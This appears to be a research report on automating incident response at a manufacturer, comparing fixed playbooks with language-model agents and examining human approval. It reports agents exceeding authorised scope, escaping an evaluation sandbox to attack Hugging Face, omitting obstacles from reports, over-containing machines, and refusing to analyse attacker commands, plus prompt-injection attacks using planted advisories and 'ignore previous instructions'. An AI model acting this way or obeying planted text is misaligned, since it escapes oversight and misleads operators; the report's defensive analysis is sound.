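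Delaying updates leaves most machines without the newest protection for a while. Jason reports that McAfee's engineer suggested delaying them so that other customers would find the faults, and asks what happens if everybody delays. Somebody has to install each update first, and the vendor's own computers are the fairest choice. McAfee's customers also asked for a feature that would hold each update on test machines for a set time, such as four hours, and then release it automatically. According to Krebs on Security (2010), McAfee released the bad file at 9 a.m. Eastern time, and its statement that it had withdrawn the file appeared shortly before 2 p.m. A four-hour hold could have expired before then, so a person or a program must check that the test machines still work before the update goes further.

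The first part of Cloudflare's Fail Small plan applies staged release to configuration, the settings and data files that control how software behaves. Cloudflare already released new software in stages, first to its own employees, then to free users and then to growing shares of other customers. Configuration skipped these steps, and a new security rule reached 90% of servers within seconds. Under the plan, each team defines in advance which measurements show that a change has failed and how to respond. If a stage fails, the system automatically reverses the change and can page the team. Cloudflare concluded that near-instant release is often useful but rarely necessary.

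Data like Cloudflare's bot file, which changes every five minutes, can't wait an hour at each stage, so its staging has to be much faster. Under the second part of the plan, which covers faults that get through anyway, software that receives an unreadable file should fall back on settings known to work. In November, Cloudflare's network could have let traffic through with an approximate bot score, at worst judging bots less accurately for a few hours.

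Letting traffic through when a check fails also lets attackers through, and Cloudflare expects to let customers of some services choose whether to allow or block traffic in that case. For the manufacturer's workstations, keeping the last working rules is better than crashing. A machine that is already isolated should stay isolated when the security software fails, because releasing it could reconnect an intruder.

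### Stopping on abnormal volume

An automatic stop halts software when its actions or errors rise far above normal. In Cloudflare's December outage, automated alerts led staff to declare an incident three minutes after the change that caused it, but staff didn't reverse the change until 09:11. If the alerts had triggered an automatic reversal, the outage might have lasted about five minutes instead of 25.

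At the manufacturer's rate of 40 isolations a month, five unrelated ones in an hour would almost never happen by chance. A fifth isolation within an hour therefore probably means that an attack is spreading or that a rule is faulty. Software can't distinguish the two from the count alone. A person often can, quickly, by checking whether the same rule flagged the same program each time and whether that program has been on the machines for years.

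For this reason, the stop should treat detection rules and isolated machines differently. It can withdraw a new rule automatically, because the old rules still work. It shouldn't release machines that are already isolated, since some may contain an intruder. Like a cap, it should hold further isolations for a person to review.

### Recovering when the tool is down

Several of these outages disabled the tools that staff needed for repairs. McAfee's management tool couldn't reach the broken machines, and Cloudflare's administration tool depended on the storage service it was supposed to restore. In Cloudflare's two later outages, its login protections kept employees from reaching systems they needed, and some tools were unavailable because they depended on each other.

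In the third part of its Fail Small plan, Cloudflare is removing such circular dependencies and revising its "break glass" procedures, which temporarily give selected staff extra access in an emergency. Companies have to guard break-glass accounts closely because they are powerful, but the accounts are useless if they depend on the login service that has failed.

The manufacturer can prepare in the same way at little cost. It can keep emergency administrator passwords and recovery keys for encrypted disks offline, along with a tested repair script on USB drives. Once a year, staff can switch off access to the EDR console and try to repair a test workstation and a test server without it.

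They also need to decide the order of repairs beforehand. At 30 minutes of manual work per machine, the manufacturer's four help-desk workers would need more than six working weeks to repair 2,000 workstations. The production scheduler should come first, then the machines that staff need to repair the others.

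## Language-model agents compared with fixed playbooks

If the manufacturer allows software to isolate up to five office workstations a night without approval, it still has to choose whether a fixed playbook or a security agent decides when to do so. A playbook applies conditions that somebody wrote months earlier, while an agent judges each alert as it arrives.

### One alert handled both ways

At 2:10 a.m., EDR reports that a program on the accounts workstation is reading stored passwords. The playbook checks five conditions:

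- The alert has high confidence.
- The machine is on the list of office workstations.
- The program is not on the list of approved test tools.
- The time is between 6 p.m. and 8 a.m.
- Software has isolated fewer than five machines since a person last reset the count.

If all five hold, the playbook isolates the machine, disables the accountant's account and pages the on-call lead. Otherwise it only pages the lead. This takes seconds, because the company made every decision when it wrote the list.

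Given the same alert, the agent might look up the program, then check the accountant's recent logins, and find the attempt to reach the file server. It then has to decide whether it has enough evidence to act, which action to take, and which machines and accounts to act on, all of which the playbook fixes in advance.

If IT forgot to announce its test, the playbook isolates the workstation because nobody added the program to the approved list. An agent might discover that the program came from IT's own software server an hour earlier and leave the workstation connected. If an intruder steals the passwords in a way that raises a different alert, the playbook never starts, but an agent may recognize the attack from the strange logins.

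The agent's flexibility can also lead it to the wrong answer. An intruder who controls IT's software server would leave the same record as a forgotten test, so the agent could dismiss a real theft that the playbook would have contained.

### What a company can test beforehand

A playbook with five yes-or-no conditions has 32 possible combinations, and staff could try all of them on a test workstation in an afternoon. The results stay valid until somebody changes the playbook or a product it controls. According to TechRadar's *Trust and judgement*, an opinion piece by an adviser at the security software company Splunk, failures in scripted automation usually had a clear cause: a rule had misfired, a setting needed adjusting or a data source was missing.

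This kind of test doesn't show whether the lists are right. If somebody has listed a factory computer as an office workstation, the playbook will isolate it every time.

An agent reads free text, so nobody can list all the inputs it might receive. Language models also usually choose their words partly at random, so the same alert can lead to different lookups and a different conclusion. Repeated tests therefore estimate an error rate. If an agent correctly leaves a harmless machine alone 100 times in a row, its true error rate on that alert could still be as high as about 3%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 runs without an error. The result applies only to that alert, model and set of instructions, so the company has to repeat the test when the vendor changes the model.

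Giving agents a larger budget for investigations may not help much. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a larger budget predicted success less strongly when agents investigated recorded attacks than when they attempted hacking challenges.

### What agents did with containment tools

Barnes (2026), in *OpenSec*, gave language models the power to contain a simulated intrusion and counted the actions they took. In each episode, an attacker sends a fraudulent email, uses a stolen password, moves to another machine, reaches valuable data and tries to send it out. Another language model plays the attacker, but fixed rules keep it to these stages.

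The model under test has 15 steps. It can search logs, open alerts and emails, isolate a machine, block a domain or reset a user's account, and it finishes by submitting a report. The attack continues while it investigates. The scoring program counts only the actions the model takes, so a model that writes "I should isolate this machine" but doesn't isolate it gets no credit for containment.

Barnes ran four models through 40 episodes each at "standard", the hardest of three difficulty levels. The figures in the table come from Barnes, except for the fourth column, which is the third column divided by the second.

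| Model | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with a wrong containment | Wrong containment, as a share of episodes where it acted | Containments with trusted evidence first | Average step of first containment | Wrong containments per correct one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 83% | 37.5% | 4.1 | 0.43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 72% | 39.2% | 10.6 | 0.44 |
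| Gemini 3 Flash | 75% | 57.5% | 77% | 42.9% | 8.6 | 0.44 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 70% | 54.2% | 9.0 | 0.42 |

The third column, which Barnes calls the false positive rate, is the share of episodes in which the model took at least one wrong containment action, even if it also took the right one. GPT-5.2 did so in 33 of its 40 episodes (82.5%), but the last column implies that about three in ten of its actions were wrong. Barnes calls that column blast radius, although it doesn't measure harm to the business.

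Every model identified the real threat when it acted, so Barnes concludes that the weakness was a lack of restraint. GPT-5.2 typically began containment at the fourth step, before the attacker had moved to another machine, and took its mistaken actions alongside the correct one.

Sonnet 4.5 looks far more careful in large part because it contained nothing in 15 episodes. It made at least one wrong containment in 18 of the 25 episodes where it acted (72%). GPT-5.2's rate was 83%, and chance could explain the gap. In all 15 episodes without containment, the attacker reached the last stage, according to *Frontier security agents lack restraint* (2026), a blog post in which Barnes extends the test to eight models. Doing nothing while an intruder exports data does not help the manufacturer.

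An overall score hides both problems. OpenSec awards a point for each correct containment and deducts half a point for each wrong one, up to a limit, but deducts nothing for failing to contain. GPT-5.2 scored 3.07 overall and Sonnet 4.5 scored 2.37.

Checking evidence first did not prevent mistakes either. Barnes counts a containment as evidence-based if the model had already retrieved trusted evidence about its target, whether or not that evidence justified the action. In the larger test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked before 72.2% of its containments, the highest share of any model, but still made a wrong containment in 92.5% of episodes. Claude Opus 4.6 made one in 97.5% of episodes. Both models were newer than Sonnet 4.5.

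In the post, Barnes attributes some of the errors to habit. All eight models began with nearly the same lookups in the same order, whatever the scenario. GPT-5.2 regularly isolated the second machine in the simulated network and blocked harmless billing and personnel sites, often before searching for evidence about them. Barnes suspects that the models learned standard response procedures in training and that their makers reward helpfulness more than restraint. The explanation about rewards is speculative, since the companies don't publish their training methods. If the habits are real, an agent can follow a fixed routine, as a playbook does, without anyone having written it down or tested it.

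Barnes also tried to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, to show restraint. After training, the model contained something in 75% of episodes and made a wrong containment in 70% of episodes.

### How far to trust the OpenSec results

OpenSec is a simulation by one author and covers one common type of attack. Every episode contains a real intrusion, so the results don't show how often a model would isolate a machine after a false alarm, and most alerts are false alarms. With only 40 episodes, Sonnet 4.5's actual false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 60%. The paper lists only 20 standard scenarios for evaluation but reports results on 40, and it doesn't compare the models with human analysts.

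The test settings may have made the models look worse than they would in a product. According to the notes to OpenSec (2026), the project's online leaderboard, each response could use at most 600 tokens (words or parts of words). Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 also ran without the extended reasoning that commercial products can switch on. However, Barnes found that models took containment actions less often in early versions of the simulation, which lacked realistic information about where evidence came from. Results that depend this much on details of the simulation may not carry over to the manufacturer's network.

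Newer models have since replaced all of these. Nobody appears to have published an independent rerun or results for their successors, so the figures shouldn't be used as an error rate for a current product. OpenSec is more useful as a list of things to measure: wrong targets, missed intrusions and actions taken before checking. A buyer should ask for all three from the same test, because a vendor could improve any one by making another worse.

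### Hostile text in the evidence

An agent has to read text that intruders write, including emails, file names and some log entries. Language models receive this text through the same channel as their instructions, so they can mistake content they should only examine for a command they should follow. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) calls this failure "instruction boundary collapse". Planting such commands is called prompt injection.

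An intruder in the manufacturer's network could send the accountant an email that looks like a security notice and names the production scheduler as the source of the infection. When the agent reads the email during its investigation, it might isolate the scheduler. That would stop the factory even though the intruder never gained access to that machine.

OpenSec plants hostile text in every scenario. Obvious commands, such as "ignore previous instructions", worked on the four original models in at most 7% of episodes. Text disguised as ordinary security material, such as a fake advisory or log entry, worked in 15 to 25%. Attempts that used several steps or languages worked in up to 10%. In the larger test, disguised text worked on Opus 4.6 in 45% of episodes.

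These rates may overstate the danger. Barnes counts a violation whenever a model calls a tool with a detail that appeared only in the planted text, such as a domain name. Read literally, that definition includes searching the logs for the domain, which a careful analyst would also do.

Newer models may resist prompt injection better. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But the manufacturer can't learn from that comparison how often an attack still succeeds, and an intruder can keep rewriting the text until one version works.

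It is safer to assume that an attacker will eventually persuade the agent to use any permission it has. If the agent can isolate only office workstations, up to five a night, the worst planted message costs the manufacturer about $1,000, at the earlier estimate of $200 each. If it can also isolate the scheduler, one message could cost $250,000. This is a reason to limit the agent's authority even if it performs well on ordinary alerts, because its average error rate doesn't show how it handles cases designed by an attacker.

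An attacker can also write text that leads an agent to do nothing, for instance by describing the password theft as an approved test. The manufacturer can guard against this by having a playbook page the lead for every password-theft alert, whatever the agent concludes. A playbook that only compares a program's fingerprint with a list cannot follow instructions in an email. However, an intruder who takes control of the response platform could misuse either the agent or the playbook.

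### Instructions are weaker than permissions

A company can tell an agent never to isolate servers, or it can give the agent a login without permission to isolate them. Recent events at OpenAI are a strong argument for restricting the login's permissions.

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. In some tests, it also gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

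Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* also reports that the model sometimes turned to outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe. It had also become better at finishing tasks instead of giving up early. Jain said it was difficult to balance persistence with staying in scope. A security response agent needs both, because it is of little use if it gives up when a log is missing and dangerous if it works around a missing permission.

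OpenAI had reported only 25 days earlier that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorized scope. So the next version of a model can be worse at staying within scope, and a manufacturer whose vendor switches models automatically could lose the behavior it tested. OpenAI ran these tests internally, and they did not test security response. They show that instructions can fail, but the press reports give no failure rates.

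OpenAI also describes an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute whose written instructions named the simulated networks that agents could attack and several systems they could not. The agents had live internet access to download tools, and some acted outside the limits in the instructions. OpenAI lists 19 events, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest another laboratory's models.

OpenAI has since relied more on enforced limits. It resumed training its most capable models only after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

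Enforced limits can fail too. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a security evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Forrester's *An AI security facepalm* explains that the agents had only a narrow connection for downloading software, but found an unknown flaw in it and used that flaw to reach the open internet. Those models were trying to overcome obstacles, with some safeguards reduced, so their case is more extreme than that of a defensive agent. Even if the agent's role in Defender covers only office workstations, the manufacturer should still test that the agent's login cannot isolate a server.

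The record of what the agent did should also come from the EDR console. thezvi's commentary *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the newer models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports. An agent might report that it contained an intrusion but omit that one workstation never received the order.

### An agent that chooses among playbooks

A hybrid design combines an agent's investigation with actions the company has already tested. The agent reads the evidence and picks one playbook from a short list, and a separate program runs it. The manufacturer's list might include isolating the workstation, ending the user's sessions, paging the lead with a proposal, and closing the alert.

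The program should supply the playbook's target. If the alert names the accounts workstation, the isolation playbook can then act only on that machine. GPT-5.2's tendency to block harmless billing sites would do no damage, and a planted message could not redirect the isolation to the scheduler. If the agent could enter any machine name, even a well-tested playbook could isolate the wrong machine.

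Fixed targets can delay containment. When the agent finds that the intruder has moved to a second workstation, it can't isolate that machine until EDR raises an alert there or the lead approves. The company could relax this rule by letting the agent name any office workstation that had a login from the first one in the past hour, with the program checking the login records itself.

SentinelOne, an EDR vendor, announced a similar product in August 2026. Help Net Security's *SentinelOne expands security operations automation with governed AI* describes how SentinelOne's agent, Purple AI, investigates an alert and passes its verdict and evidence to an automated workflow. A language model then chooses the next step and can call "validated response snippets", blocks of actions that a customer's team builds once and reuses. Customers decide where the software may act alone and where it must stop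 for approval.

SentinelOne says Purple AI handles more than 8,500 critical investigations a day, but the announcement doesn't include the share of correct verdicts or the number of responses that ran without approval. The new workflow features were not yet generally available. The announcement is also unclear on whether the model can fill in the target of a snippet, so a buyer should ask.

The hybrid still depends on the agent to choose a playbook well, and sometimes the agent may not choose one at all. Forrester reports that when Hugging Face investigated the July attack, commercial models refused to analyze the attackers' live commands. If the agent refuses or takes more than two minutes, the manufacturer's program could run the ordinary playbook, which for password theft means isolating the workstation and paging the lead.

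### When each design deserves more authority

A playbook should have more authority when its alerts are usually right. Suppose 90 of every 100 password-theft alerts are real and, as before, a wrong isolation costs $200 and the average loss from waiting is $1,000. A playbook that isolates every machine saves $90,000 and wastes $2,000, for a net gain of $88,000. An agent that spares all ten healthy machines but dismisses 15 real thefts gains only $75,000. To match the playbook, the agent could miss no more than two real thefts.

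An agent's investigation is worth more when most alerts are false. Suppose only 10 of every 100 suspicious logins on workstations are real. Isolating all of the workstations would save $10,000 and waste $18,000, so the playbook shouldn't act alone. If the agent picks out 15 alerts, nine of them real, isolating those machines saves $9,000 and wastes $1,200. The chance that an alert is real rises from 10% across all alerts to 60% among those the agent picked, well above the 17% threshold for isolating a workstation.

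These figures are invented, and the manufacturer would have to confirm the agent's 60% with its own alerts. Once it has, the hybrid should get the authority to isolate at night, because it uses the agent's judgement while the program limits the targets.

An agent that can choose any action and any target should have wide permission to read and very little permission to act. It is most useful in unfamiliar attacks that no playbook covers, and in those cases the lead should approve its plan. Even at night, a program can first run the narrow isolation playbook on the machine that raised the alert, which gives the lead time to read what the agent proposes for the rest of the network.

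## Which actions need human approval, and whether approval works

The ratings of damage and reversibility give the manufacturer a simple rule with three settings:

- Approval: a person agrees beforehand, because a mistake would harm much of the business or nobody could undo it quickly.
- Notice: software acts at once and tells a named person, who may reverse the action. This suits mistakes that affect a few people and take minutes to undo.
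- Audit: software acts, and somebody checks a sample of its actions later. This suits everything smaller.

| Action | If it is a mistake | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Quarantine an exact copy of known malware on one workstation | One program may stop working until someone restores the file | Audit |
| Isolate an office workstation | One person can't work for a few minutes | Notice, up to the cap of five |
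| Lock the finance chief's account | Payments wait until someone unlocks it | Notice, by phone |
| Remove a firewall rule | An application may fail weeks later | Approval to delete the rule, notice to disable it |
| Isolate the production scheduler | The factory may stop | Approval |
| Shut down the factory | Everything stops for hours or weeks | Approval |

Whether an action needs approval can depend on how many machines it affects. Quarantining one file on 4,000 workstations would repeat McAfee's mistake, so the manufacturer should require approval for any order that covers more than a handful of machines.

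Requiring approval for workstations on weekdays would take little time, but each request would use some of the attention the lead needs for the scheduler.

### What the six-agency guidance says

On May 1, 2026, cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint advice, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. It tells organizations to "Prevent agents from autonomously executing high impact actions or outputs without prior human approval". Its examples of actions where an error is serious enough to need a checkpoint are "system resets, network egress [traffic leaving the network] or deletion of critical records". Requests to delete logs should also require human approval.

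The agencies want the need for approval to be "determined by system designers or operators, not delegated to the agentic AI system". The manufacturer's agent therefore may not decide that isolating the scheduler is harmless this time and skip the lead's approval. It may ask for approval when the rules don't require it, because the guidance also tells organizations to make agents stop and escalate when a situation is uncertain.

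The guidance leaves each organization to decide which actions are "high impact", based on their impact, likelihood and reversibility. An organization could therefore let an agent isolate workstations without approval. Another sentence is stricter: "organisations should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Read literally, it would rule out an agent isolating the scheduler, even with the lead's approval. The manufacturer could comply by letting the agent gather evidence while the lead isolates the machine herself. The guidance mainly concerns systems built on language models, so it largely doesn't cover fixed playbooks.

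The announcement by CISA (2026), one of the two US agencies involved, mentions limited access and "robust oversight mechanisms" but leaves out the approval rule, which is the most relevant part.

### What the approver sees

When an approval request reads only "Isolate SRV-014?", the lead sees the server's name but not what isolating it would do. Users of AI agents that work on their files face the same problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of damage, and in 31 of them the user had approved a prompt that was hard to interpret, typically because it showed a command but not its effects.

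The manufacturer's request should therefore say that SRV-014 schedules production, that the factory has work until four, and that releasing the machine takes one minute. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permissions, likewise suggests that prompts should show whether an action can be undone. The request should also include any fact that weighs against the proposed action, such as a software installation that IT logged an hour earlier. The evidence should come directly from the EDR console, not from the agent's summary.

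More detail can make review worse. In the user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), participants who read a long list of an agent's steps missed small errors that mattered. A redesigned display cut the time participants took to find errors. For the lead reviewing an action at 2 a.m., a half-screen summary with links to the records is probably better than the full transcript.

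### Nights, time limits and silence

Because the on-call lead may take 40 minutes to answer at night, the manufacturer needs a second person who has the same access and has practiced using it. Some products automatically send an unanswered approval request to someone else after a time limit. Splunk's *Configure the response times for service level agreements* describes a limit for each severity level.

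Default time limits for approval can be far too long for containment. Kaspersky's *Configuring manual approval of response actions* lists a default of 60 minutes, about twice the average breakout time. The manufacturer might give the lead ten minutes before the request goes to her backup.

If neither answers, the company needs a rule for whether to act or wait. Sophos, which runs security monitoring for other companies, lets customers choose either. In the "Collaborate" mode of Sophos' *MDR threat response*, its staff need written authorization to respond to a threat. Customers can tick a box that lets Sophos act anyway if it has phoned all their contacts and nobody has answered. This is sensible when ransomware is spreading and every contact is asleep. But a Sophos analyst still makes the decision, so this example is weaker support for letting software act when nobody answers.

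By default, Microsoft's tool for investigating suspicious mail doesn't delete messages or turn off mail forwarding until a member of the security team approves, according to Microsoft. Waiting for approval protects customers from losing legitimate mail, but fraudulent messages may stay in mailboxes in the meantime. Since late 2025, customers have been able to let the software approve more of these deletions itself, though this option is off by default, according to Handsontek's *Microsoft Defender for Office 365*.

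Holding an action is clearly right when the agent itself is the danger. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, has an "auto mode" in which a separate model checks risky actions. If that model keeps blocking the agent and no person is available, the software ends the process, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains. Nothing gets worse while a stopped coding task waits, but an attacker keeps working while the response to an intrusion is on hold.

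If nobody answers within 20 minutes, the manufacturer could have software cut only the scheduler's connections to the office network and leave its connections to the factory machines open. Staff would have to test beforehand that production continues.

### How well people review requests

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomized experiment with 2,784 people who checked labels suggested by AI. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort or when they had a favorable view of AI. Approval fatigue is a related problem in which people who see many requests stop looking closely at them.

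Anthropic has published the best-known figures on approval fatigue. Its first article on auto mode reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported 97%. These rates alone are weak evidence of fatigue, because most of the commands were probably harmless and rightly accepted.

The August article also describes a better test, in which the researchers replaced one prompt in a coding session with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the person approved it. Only 143 of 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

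Anthropic sells the product that did best in this comparison, and the testers worked in a test environment where they had nothing of their own to lose. But low stakes alone don't easily explain the drop over a session, since the stakes were the same throughout.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did so more often than those who didn't. The survey relies on self-reports and can't show why.

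People are less prone to automation bias when they know the subject. *A Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks like their own work. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumor cells in tissue, then saw an AI estimate. They abandoned a correct judgment after wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 cases, about 7%. Time pressure didn't make these errors more frequent but seemed to make them larger. These experts had formed a view before they saw the advice, a protection that an on-call lead lacks when reading the agent's conclusion first.

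Evidence from SOCs is thin. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), researchers built an AI assistant inside a working SOC, and analysts reused its output in more than 90% of their closing reports. Analysts became more comfortable trusting the assistant as they adapted it to their needs. That trust may have been deserved, but the reuse rate doesn't show how many of the reused answers were right. Practitioners interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) were more concerned about over-reliance than invented facts. The paper proposes comparing analysts with and without AI help under time pressure, which would answer the question more directly.

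The 71% threshold for isolating the scheduler without waiting assumed that the lead catches every false alert. If she caught only 13.6% of them, the threshold would fall to about 25%. Her real catch rate is probably much higher, because she would see only a few such requests a year and could phone the factory, but the manufacturer doesn't know the rate and has to find out.

### Forty requests a shift

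Suppose the manufacturer required approval for every response action, including each quarantined file and blocked address, and the lead received 40 requests in an eight-hour shift. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take 200 minutes, or 42% of her shift. She could finish in 20 minutes by spending 30 seconds on each, but that would hardly be a review.

Requests also tend to arrive together during an attack. If six come at once, she answers the sixth after 30 minutes, later than the average breakout. More tools may not free her time. SecureWorld's *Why AI Is Actually Increasing the Cognitive Load on Cyber Teams* reports that 63% of respondents to a survey by ISC2, a professional association, said they spent more time reviewing and validating AI output.

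If the rule leaves only four of the 40 requests for approval, she can spend 15 minutes on each and still save 140 minutes. Auditing four of the other 36, at five minutes each, reduces the saving to 120 minutes.

### Is approval worthless?

The newsletter Resilient Cyber concluded from the 93% figure that the human in the loop no longer works as a meaningful safety control. The planted-command test found something close to that for people who click through dozens of commands a day. But it doesn't follow that approval fails for a few large decisions. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans it presents, though some of the plan rejections surely reflect taste rather than danger. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems.

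Sending fewer requests is the remedy with the most support. Microsoft has argued for passing only higher-impact or uncertain actions to people, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The drop from 17% to 5% suggests that shorter queues help, but even the early testers missed five out of six dangerous commands. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) also found that every commercial method of reducing prompts either lets more actions run unchecked or depends on a correctly configured sandbox, a closed environment that limits what the agent can reach. The manufacturer has to test its own equivalents, the cap of five and a login that can't isolate servers.

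Another remedy is to approve policies in advance, but a controlled study found that this can weaken protection. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who approved each action individually blocked about 60% of those seven. People who first wrote rules for categories such as spending or deleting saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but their blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower.

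Participants could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions were left until the action came up. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went through, 133 had a person's approval at the time. The "never" rules blocked all 31 unrequested actions they covered. A security team writing rules for its own network may do better than volunteers working with four broad categories, but nobody appears to have tested that. In the manufacturer's table, "approval" is equivalent to "ask", so the company should use it sparingly and write "never" wherever it can, such as for deleting logs.

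Rechecking a sample means having a second person examine some approved requests without seeing the lead's reasons. There appears to be no published test of whether this improves security approvals, but it can reveal wrong ones. If one approval in ten is wrong, five rechecks a month have a 41% chance of including at least one bad approval, and the 15 in a quarter have a 79% chance, though the rechecker still has to notice the error.

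Planted test cases measure reviewers directly. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes sending reviewers wrong but harmless requests that the system blocks before they take effect, and tracking how quickly people answer and how often they reject or edit a proposal. It argues that if approval is a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than the policy specifies. Anthropic's experiment shows that planted requests work as a measurement, but it didn't test whether planting them regularly makes people more careful.

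The number of planted requests will be small, so a lead who rejects all ten could still miss about a quarter of such requests in the long run. Failures are more informative. If she approves two of the first five planted requests to isolate the scheduler, the manufacturer should stop counting her approval as a safeguard and restrict the agent's login until something else protects the machine.

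## Lessons from automated air and missile defense

Armed forces have faced the same choice as the manufacturer for decades. They let software fire certain weapons while a crew watches, and researchers and official bodies have studied cases in which crews and software shot down the wrong aircraft.

### Why some defenses fire without approval

A crew facing a short-range missile has little time to respond. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) give a flight time of six to seven minutes for Iraq's Al Hussein missile and three to four for its Al Samoud. The crew has less time than that because the radar must first find the missile. In a saturation attack, many missiles arrive at once, and a crew that approves each shot may still be judging the first missile when the last one lands.

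In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley accepts that defending against such attacks requires a high level of automation. Hawley, an engineering psychologist, began studying the US Army's Patriot missile system in the late 1970s and has since become less optimistic about automated weapons.

According to the slides, failing to launch could kill thousands of people, while shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten. With 10 deaths for C and 1,000 for L, the earlier formula gives a threshold of about 1%, so a crew should fire at once even if there is only a 1-in-50 chance that the object is a missile. Most missiles that get through would kill fewer than 1,000 people, so the real threshold is higher, but it is still low enough to explain why designers preferred speed.

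The number of wrong shots also depends on where the weapon is and what it may shoot at. Few friendly objects come close to a single ship, and a rule that covers only objects flying like a missile excludes most aircraft. The case for firing without approval is strongest when the attack is fast, the defended area is small and the permitted targets are narrowly defined.

### How Patriot, Aegis and Phalanx work

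Patriot is a land-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft, and Aegis does similar work on US Navy ships. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, compares the two systems' operating modes. On both systems, crews set the level of automation for identifying an object separately from the level for firing at it.

| What the software does | Patriot | Aegis | What a person does |
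|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the object on radar | Manual identification | Manual identification | Labels it as friendly, unknown or hostile |
| Labels the object | Automatic identification | Identification doctrine | May check the label |
| Picks out threatening targets | Semi-automatic engagement | Auto SM doctrine | Orders each shot |
| Fires at targets that meet set conditions | Automatic engagement | Auto-Special doctrine | May stop the engagement |

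An Aegis "doctrine" is a set of conditions, such as an object's location, speed and course, that the crew switches on. Both systems also use identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically.

When a crew combines automatic identification with semi-automatic engagement, a person orders every shot, but software has already labeled the targets hostile. The manufacturer's on-call lead is in the same position when she approves an isolation after reading only the agent's verdict.

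Phalanx, a shipboard gun system, fits the three conditions well because it protects one ship from things that are already close. ARI's policy report *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists Phalanx with Patriot and Aegis among weapons that can select and engage targets by themselves under defined conditions.

Patriot fits them less well. According to Hawley, its automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there are many more aircraft and the radar picture is more ambiguous. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use the automatic mode. Crews used it against Iraqi missiles in 1991, and the Army came away very confident in it. The Army then cut crews' training and staffed them with less experienced people. By 2002, it had made automatic engagement the default in its official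 guidance.

### Two friendly aircraft in 2003

Patriot did its main job well during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Defense Science Board (2005), an advisory committee to the Pentagon, found that Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. It counted eight successes and a probable ninth, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. But Patriot units also shot down two coalition aircraft, killing three people.

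The first was a British Tornado, which the software classified as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. Patriot units were not assigned to shoot at aircraft, but the rules permitted the shot because units were allowed to defend themselves.

Commanders then wanted a second look before any further launch. Hawley writes that units switched their launchers to standby but left the software in automatic mode. Later, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile on the screens, and the officer directing several batteries ordered the launchers to ready. According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to prepare, but because the software was in automatic mode, a launcher fired without any further order once it was ready. The interceptor found no ballistic missile, and its seeker picked up a US Navy F/A-18 instead.

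CSET gives a slightly different account, in which Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the shot in some of the incidents, though it does not specify which ones. In both accounts, the crews trusted a wrong label, so the person who could have stopped the shot was not an independent check.

The Defense Science Board identified several causes. IFF performed very poorly, as it had in exercises. Patriot batteries received little information from other radars. The operating procedure was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That approach suited heavy missile attacks, but in this war coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile that Patriot engaged.

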